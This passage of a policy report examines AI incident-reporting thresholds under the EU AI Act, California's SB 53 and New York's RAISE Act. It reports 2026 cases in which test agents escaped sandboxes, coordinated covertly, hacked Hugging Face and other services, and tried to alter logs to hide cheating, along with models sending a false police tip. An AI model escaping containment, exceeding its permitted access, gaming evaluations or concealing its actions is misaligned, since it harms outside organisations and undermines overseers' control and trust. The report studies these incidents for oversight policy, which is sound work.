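An AI system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug and kills one patient would meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the death, because the model didn't deceive anyone and nobody lost control of it. But the EU definition excludes most near misses. If a nurse noticed the wrong dose in time, the error wouldn't count as a serious incident, even if the same system was making the same mistake in 50 other hospitals.

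Under Article 73, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must tell national market surveillance authorities about serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and medical devices. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. One aim of reporting is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced the draft guidance. A report of one injury can reveal a risk of many more, but only after the first has happened.

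Most frontier models fall under a different article of the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, whose reporting duties are in Article 55. Their providers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

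The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Companies that sign it agree to much the same deadlines as in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights by a person or by the model itself. This is closer to an event-type trigger than anything in Article 3(49) because it doesn't depend on injury, although the company still has to judge whether the breach is serious. Reports should also give the chain of events, the root cause and any connected patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't have to be reported.

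The code is voluntary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but only a harmonised technical standard would give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment to the AI Act. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules will apply to systems in listed areas of use from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August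 2028. Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined whether the criteria in such rules would cover the incidents they are meant to cover. They built a framework from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance, then applied it to ten incidents. They also varied details of each incident to see when the result would change.

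The framework sorts incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Its eight criteria ask:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without harm.
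4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that analysts should assess them together?
5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic, the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

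| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| The AI agent platform Moltbook exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
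| Police in India disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

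The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign, which met the criteria for immediate escalation. The ricin plot was screened out because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the military case because of the exclusion, and the school shooting because AI had been a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it. The Moltbook leak did little known harm but met the near-miss criterion.

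Incidents made up of many small harms were harder to classify. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour. Gomez and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases qualified for escalation under the framework only because its fourth criterion let analysts add the small harms together.

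From the exercise and their reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

**Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer can see that somebody has stolen its weights or used its model to plan a biological attack, but it may never see the resulting harm. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. International health rules already do this by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues found that only California's deception clause, among the triggers in SB 53 and the AI Act, clearly applies without confirmed harm.

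**Judging each incident alone.** SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could happen in a single incident, and neither law has a working method for combining related incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule would help in the earlier example of the 300 hotel groups, if somebody could see all the break-ins.

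Developers can't easily tell from a model's logs whether its behavior infringed an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are much clearer, but they miss moderate harm, such as a breach that distresses 10,000 people. DORA sets lower thresholds that are also measurable, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 of losses.

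Incident rules look for distinct events, but psychological harm to chatbot users has no clear beginning or end. Counting it as an incident would trigger a rule constantly, while excluding it would mean the rule never detected it. Banks set a tolerable level of fraud losses and investigate when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, but developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and monitor them continuously.

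The study is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring them. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often any law would miss a serious failure, and Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover particular kinds of risk. They acknowledge that other assessors might classify the incidents differently. Most importantly, they tested their own framework, not SB 53 or the AI Act, and had no independent list of correct answers to check their results against.

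The severity scores also depended heavily on judgement. The paper reports that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm met the scale's numerical description of the fourth level in any one category, yet it counts both as severe enough to escalate once the small harms were combined. This may be the right decision, but the scale alone doesn't explain it.

The argument about confirmed harm is stronger because anyone can check it against the wording of the laws, without relying on the sample or the framework.

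### Reasons to keep the definitions narrow

Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had a point. One of the four events it listed was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". AI agents do this routinely. An agent repairing a program may install a tool, search the internet and rewrite a second file, none of which the user mentioned. The developer would have had 72 hours to decide which of these steps gave evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. For the final version, DWT advises developers to make sure they can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident before the deadline.

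A narrow definition isn't always clear. Unauthorized copying of model weights is a broader trigger than California's, and much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk". The amendments to the RAISE Act removed some vague reportable events, but they also removed the theft of weights, which was one of the clearest.

Regulators' capacity is a better reason for caution. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Both states require their offices to review every incident report from a developer. If five developers each reported 20 minor failures a week, an office would receive 5,200 reports a year, and one full-time reviewer could spend about 20 minutes on each. The reviewer could easily miss a report of a new way to escape. New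 York can at least expand its office as the work grows, because large developers must pay its running costs.

Developers also worry about trade secrets and security. A good account of how an agent escaped could help another agent escape, and California's legislators found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety. This is a strong argument for keeping some reports confidential, which both states already do. It supports a high reporting threshold only if the government can't keep the reports safe. That is a reasonable worry about any office that collects descriptions of unfixed weaknesses.

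A narrow law may also have been the only kind that could pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's previous frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". Legislators did make one part of SB 53 stricter by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which an earlier Assembly analysis had put at more than 100 deaths.

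Legislators will learn little from incidents that nobody has to report, so starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident limits the evidence they can use to decide whether to widen it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. Its required review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, beginning with its first annual report in 2028.

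## The AI break-ins of 2026 measured against each threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It was the most serious of the intrusions and unintended actions by AI models that became public between July and October. Developers had no clear duty to report any of them under US securities law, data-breach law or California's SB 53, and lawyers disagree about what the EU's AI Act required.

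### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the sandbox, went online, and attacked Hugging Face because it might have the answers.

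METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) points out that the scale was much larger than people had believed.

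OpenAI later reported that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for its internal systems. They stole no customer data, according to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Much of the attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because many agents already had the right answer. They kept going for days because they wrongly inferred from published code that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

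Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July, five days after the agents first got in, it published a notice and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* sets out the sequence). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

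Hugging Face, the victim, therefore brought the break-in to light, and OpenAI chose to explain it. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. It is less clear whether OpenAI told the US government. When The National (2026) asked, the FBI declined to comment, and the White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not replied by publication.

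### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem almost two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using such notes to share ways of reaching the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded that service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July agents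 had internet access again.

A high legal threshold can't explain why this information didn't reach those leaders, because the people who had it worked for the same company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

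A legal duty might have helped by forcing someone to take the June alert to a lawyer or a senior manager, but the deadline would have mattered. If California had required a report of any escape within its usual 15 days, and OpenAI had counted from 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June.

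OpenAI also had evidence of a trend but found it only afterwards. When staff reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible, they found that attempts to probe the limits of its environment and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI had software that could detect this kind of behaviour by reading the agents' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on the hacking test. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

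### Why California didn't require a report

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through the law clause by clause in July and reached the same conclusion more tentatively. Three of the four reportable events require actual harm, and the agents had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied.

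Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not "designed to elicit" such behaviour, since it was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", because an intrusion that cost little and hurt nobody seemed to them far from mass casualties.

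The case for reporting became stronger in August, when OpenAI disclosed that some agents had tried to erase or alter their logs so that the scoring system wouldn't detect the cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) described the same attempts. In July, outsiders hadn't known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI also called the episode a "warning shot" for loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it revealed no material increase in risk. A regulator could still argue that fooling a scoring system isn't the same as getting around a developer's "controls or monitoring".

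OpenAI needed weeks of investigation to establish the facts that would determine whether it had to report, and outsiders know those facts only because OpenAI published them voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that a report is supposed to produce this sort of information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

SB 53 might not apply to the model that did most of the damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal think tank LawAI, notes that no public data confirms whether the model's training exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Other states' laws would not have filled the gap, because the law Illinois has passed uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and New York's was not yet in force.

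### OpenAI's report to the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI doubts that this shows the European rules work well, because it isn't clear that OpenAI was required to report it.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident predates its rules on general-purpose models, and legislators never adapted it to them. Of the outcomes the definition lists, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits the break-in, and property here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, but neither document binds companies or courts.

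The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model most responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for the report, which would then have to cover the prototype too. If the prototype had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker, although the attack could have been just as bad.

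The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act leaves open what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems (MLex, 2026).

### More intrusions by OpenAI's agents

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that it had found a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. Four of these were part of the Hugging Face attack. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that one of the services was Modal, a cloud computing company. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices about its models' misbehaviour to 100 outside organisations by 30 September.

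The notices covered cases in which a model had got past an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had harmed a website in some other way. Some of the 100 notices may have concerned trivial incidents, so there were not necessarily 100 break-ins. Still, the notices suggest that far more had happened than anyone outside OpenAI could have guessed from its first announcement.

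Several of the cases predate the attack on Hugging Face:

- In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
- Also in May, thousands of agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) refers to a report published on 4 September, more than three months later.
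- In June, agents got into an Australian government health portal. This became public only after the Hugging Face announcement.

When asked about the German website, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. But the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company sent no formal report about RubyGems, and LawAI says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the Australian case. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly to blame for the uneven reporting. RubyGems is perhaps the best example of a case where a threshold may have affected what a regulator was told, since OpenAI reported one attack but not another within a few months.

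### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The timing suggests the Hugging Face case prompted other developers to check their records, or made it easier to admit what they had already found. Google followed in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

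Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and by 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth incident. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

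On 9 October Anthropic published a second group of incidents, including the 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website. The model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the public announcement came about five months after the first application. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

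The false tip to the Philadelphia police took 83 days to become public. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen somebody "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid forms.

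The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded Anthropic that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that models had exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

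The Hugging Face attack became public sooner than the false tip or the visa applications, partly because it was a break-in at a company with its own security team. The police department that received the false tip had little reason to suspect that an AI had written it, because police receive bad tips all the time. If the only obvious sign of a failure is an odd entry in a web form, the developer is probably the only organisation that can recognise the failure.

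Outside researchers mainly helped explain events that were already public. METR and Redwood established how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One reported having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

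### Each event against four thresholds

The table compares these events with the rules described in earlier sections. "Disputed" means that lawyers disagree about the rule or that the public facts don't settle the matter. Data-breach duties would fall on the organisation that held the data, not on the AI developer.

| Event | Securities law | Data-breach law | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
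| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Not reportable: neither company has public shareholders | Disputed: agents took credentials and internal data that might identify people | Disputed: no injury, but agents tried to alter logs | Disputed: a cyberattack, but no physical damage (OpenAI reported it) |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Not reportable: OpenAI is private | Disputed: depends on whether agents obtained users' credentials | Not reportable: no known injury or deception of OpenAI | Disputed: may count as a serious cybersecurity breach (no formal report) |
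| OpenAI: German website | Not reportable: OpenAI is private | Disputed: depends on what data the site held | Not reportable: no known injury or deception of OpenAI | Disputed: same question as RubyGems |
| OpenAI: Australian health portal | Not reportable: OpenAI is private | Disputed: depends on whether agents saw personal records | Not reportable: no known injury or deception of OpenAI | Disputed: harm outside the EU, and the same question as RubyGems |
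| Anthropic: outside organisations | Not reportable: Anthropic was private at the time | Disputed: depends on what data the models reached | Not reportable: no known injury, and no concealment | Disputed: the exemption for testing may apply |
| Meta and Google: outside companies | Not reportable: others' systems, and probably immaterial to such large companies | Disputed: depends on what data the models reached | Not reportable: no known injury or deception of the developer | Disputed: the exemption for testing may apply |
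| Anthropic: visa applications | Not reportable: Anthropic was private at the time | Not reportable: exposed nobody's data | Not reportable: no injury or deception of Anthropic | Not reportable: none of the listed harms |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Not reportable: Anthropic was private at the time | Not reportable: exposed nobody's data | Not reportable: the tip could mislead the police, not Anthropic | Not reportable: none of the listed harms |

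None of the 32 entries in the table is clearly reportable; 13 are disputed and 19 are not reportable. The table is biased, though, because it includes only events that became public. Reports to California are confidential, so a developer could have reported another incident there without outsiders knowing.

The thresholds in the four columns also fail for different reasons. Securities law doesn't cover most of these events because the companies had no public shareholders, and a lower materiality threshold wouldn't have changed that. If OpenAI had been listed, its response might have been more material than the attack itself, since it paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Whether data-breach law applies depends on which files an agent happened to open. California's injury requirement excludes nearly everything, while in the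 EU the main problem is that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

### What the events taught, compared with the harm they did

The Hugging Face attack did the most known harm and was probably also the most informative. OpenAI learned that agents working on separate tasks could find one another, divide up the work and adopt one another's goals. It learned that impossible tasks could push agents towards riskier behaviour, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from the 198 that no model had solved. It found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. One of the independent investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

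The most informative event was also the most harmful, which favours harm-based triggers. A threshold set at moderate harm, such as a serious intrusion into another company, would have caught it. But agents with no permission to communicate were already sharing ways to reach the internet in May, and OpenAI could have learned much of the same lesson then, in less detail but without a victim.

The visa applications did no known damage, but they offer a lesson about practice pages that fail to load. They also show the value of catching the first case. It happened in May, and the other 19 came at least two months later, so Anthropic could have prevented them if it had noticed the first and fixed the cause.

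The false tip also did almost no damage, but Anthropic thought it revealed enough to justify switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. The tip had shown that a list of forbidden actions will have gaps and that Anthropic could miss the resulting behaviour for two months, and neither problem is specific to police websites.

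Other developers could immediately use a lesson from Anthropic's earlier break-ins. Telling a model that it is in a simulation may be harmless when that is true, but if a configuration mistake makes it false, the model has a reason to treat real targets as practice ones. Any developer that runs hacking tests could make the same mistake, and none of the four thresholds clearly required Anthropic to warn other developers.

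### Official responses

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications or the false tip. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a less generous interpretation that costly new rules would help OpenAI keep its lead because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. Both motives could be real, but legislators would still have to judge the change on its merits.

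California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control like that in the Hugging Face case.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta also opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, then subpoenaed the company for more information about the security of its models. In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. California can therefore demand details that SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report, but it began to do so only after the company had made the attack public. The lawsuit may also make other developers more careful about what they volunteer, because OpenAI's long account of its own missed warnings is presumably useful to the state's lawyers as well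 as to engineers.

The federal response has relied on pressure and voluntary guidance. The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure just after Anthropic's October announcement, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for it. In guidance published that month, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like the kind of "control incident" the guidance describes. If so, the guidance would count them as an incident even though all four laws in the table probably don't cover them.

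European regulators already have binding powers, although it isn't certain that they apply to these attacks. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. If it does, the companies could argue that the exemption for testing covers their agents' attacks. To accept that argument, the Commission would have to explain why the exemption still applies when a test reaches somebody else's servers.

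## Do thresholds systematically hide escalating risks?

The claim that thresholds hide growing AI risks rests on four premises:

- Informative failures often do little harm.
- Reporting thresholds select failures by how much harm they did.
- People outside a company mostly learn nothing from failures it doesn't have to report.
- Small early failures share causes with large later ones.

If all four are true, a threshold hides more of an escalating risk than of a steady one. An escalating risk may begin with failures too small to report, so reports are scarcest when there is the most time to act. In the earlier Pareto example, reports took five and a half years to show what the full record showed in one year.

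The premises about harm hold up fairly well, at least for AI. The other two hold only in some circumstances. Many of the warnings described in earlier sections led to no action, for reasons that a lower threshold would not have changed.

### Harmless failures and informative ones

Some harmless failures closely resembled later disasters. Nobody was hurt when a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977, or when a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided over the Potomac in 2013. But a failure can also be both harmful and informative, as the attack on Hugging Face was. Nobody has measured how often failures are both.

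Papers on AI incidents often use hospital figures to show how much a harm-based threshold leaves out. Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of reported hospital incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. A rule that covered only major harm would exclude more than 99% of those incidents. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

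The figures don't show how many of the excluded incidents were worth reading about. They also depend on what staff chose to report. Wei and Heim apply them to AI only on the condition that AI incidents occur in similar proportions, and there is little reason to expect that they do. A hospital's mix of harmless and harmful mistakes depends on how often a nurse or pharmacist catches a wrong dose, and there is no obvious equivalent to that check when an agent leaves its test environment.

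The premise that thresholds select for harm fits AI law better than safety law in general. California and New York define most reportable events by the harm involved, whereas aviation and nuclear rules have long covered harmless events too.

### Failures that companies published anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic published several failures in 2026 that no law clearly required them to report. These disclosures are a counterexample to the claim that unreported failures stay hidden. The strongest example is the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police had dismissed it as spam, so Anthropic could probably have kept it secret.

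Still, these disclosures came when silence had become risky. The intrusion into the Australian health portal became public only after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and by the time Anthropic described the false tip, California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI. Anthropic was also 17 days from filing its prospectus, and after *In re Alphabet* a company has good reason not to present a known failure as hypothetical. Securities law may have encouraged disclosure even though no single incident was material, but nothing shows that this was Anthropic's motive.

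Two well-known developers under intense scrutiny are also a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Wei and Heim report that when US railways copied aviation's voluntary reporting system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines have, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

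### Other reasons for silence

A failure that nobody notices goes unreported whatever the threshold is. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a meeting of 36 experts, found that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. If that is right, many companies either don't detect their own failures or don't disclose them, and the threshold explains only part of the non-disclosure.

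Contracts can keep companies from understanding failures they notice. A developer knows how its model behaves in tests, while the business using the model sees how it affects customers. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses typically stop each from seeing the other's data. After an incident, neither may be able to tell whether the model or the business's setup was at fault, and each can plausibly blame the other.

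Fear of liability is a stronger rival explanation, because it explains why companies stay silent about failures well above the threshold. The earlier study of cyberattacks found that companies had withheld the more severe ones. But fear and thresholds can also work together, when companies that stay silent for fear of blame use the threshold as a legal argument for doing so. Wei and Heim report that when states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. When unclear rules required carmakers to give the federal regulator documents about safety defects, some denied that there was a defect, and one later issued a recall for the same problems the regulator had identified.

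Organisations also collect warnings and fail to act on them. The FAA had years of data on close encounters before the Washington collision, and OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face.

A reporting threshold was the main obstacle in only a few of the cases described so far. In the clearest, Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses, which the crash-reporting order did not cover. Another is the rule at PSA Airlines that pilots did not have to report announcements of nearby traffic. More often, someone withheld facts from a regulator, as at Cruise and Davis-Besse, or had the facts and left the danger in place.

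That comparison is biased against thresholds, though. Investigators can reconstruct a missed warning only if somebody recorded it, and they look hardest after a disaster. These cases would not include a failure that a company had no duty to report and then forgot.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents warn of large ones comes largely from the safety engineer Herbert Heinrich. In 1931, after studying about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones too.

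*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) summarises the objections to Heinrich's triangle. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio, and a study of healthcare found no fixed ratio. Studies also disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have similar causes.

European accident statistics do form a rough pyramid, according to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), which examines whether the pyramid is useful for prevention. The shape alone proves little, because minor and serious accidents can have different causes. If paper cuts outnumber falls from scaffolding, a chart of injuries will be wide at the bottom, but preventing paper cuts won't prevent falls.

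Yorio and Moore tested whether lesser incidents at a workplace predicted a death there the following year. They used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012, with 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. After they allowed for hours worked and for other kinds of incident, each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 1.37. The figure without those adjustments was 6.6, but large mines have more of every kind of accident.

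The table gives the average number of incidents per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people) and the adjusted change in the odds.

| Type of incident | Rate in a year followed by no death | Rate in a year followed by a death | Increase in odds of a death per extra incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 0.03 | 0.05 | 37% |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.70 | 3.62 | 1% (could be chance) |
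| Lesser reportable injury | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1% (could be chance) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 0.18 | 1.21 | 2% |

The harmless events were nearly seven times as common before a year with a death, while injuries causing lost workdays were only about twice as common. Each harmless event added little to the odds of a death, but ten more in a year would raise the odds by about 22%. Mining law lists these events by type, including roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Such events could easily kill someone, unlike a typical sprain.

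This evidence supports an event-type trigger for dangerous events better than it supports reporting everything. It is weakened, however, by the adjusted model's failure to separate coal mines from sand and gravel pits. If roof falls and deaths are both more common in coal mines, the harmless events may partly reflect the type of mine rather than the risk at a particular mine.

The study also gives some support for using a threshold. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost between 1 and 16 workdays to injuries in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none. Mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death.

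### Injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without draining any. Faulty instruments failed to warn them that the tower was overfilling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and caught fire, causing explosions that killed 15 people and injured 180.

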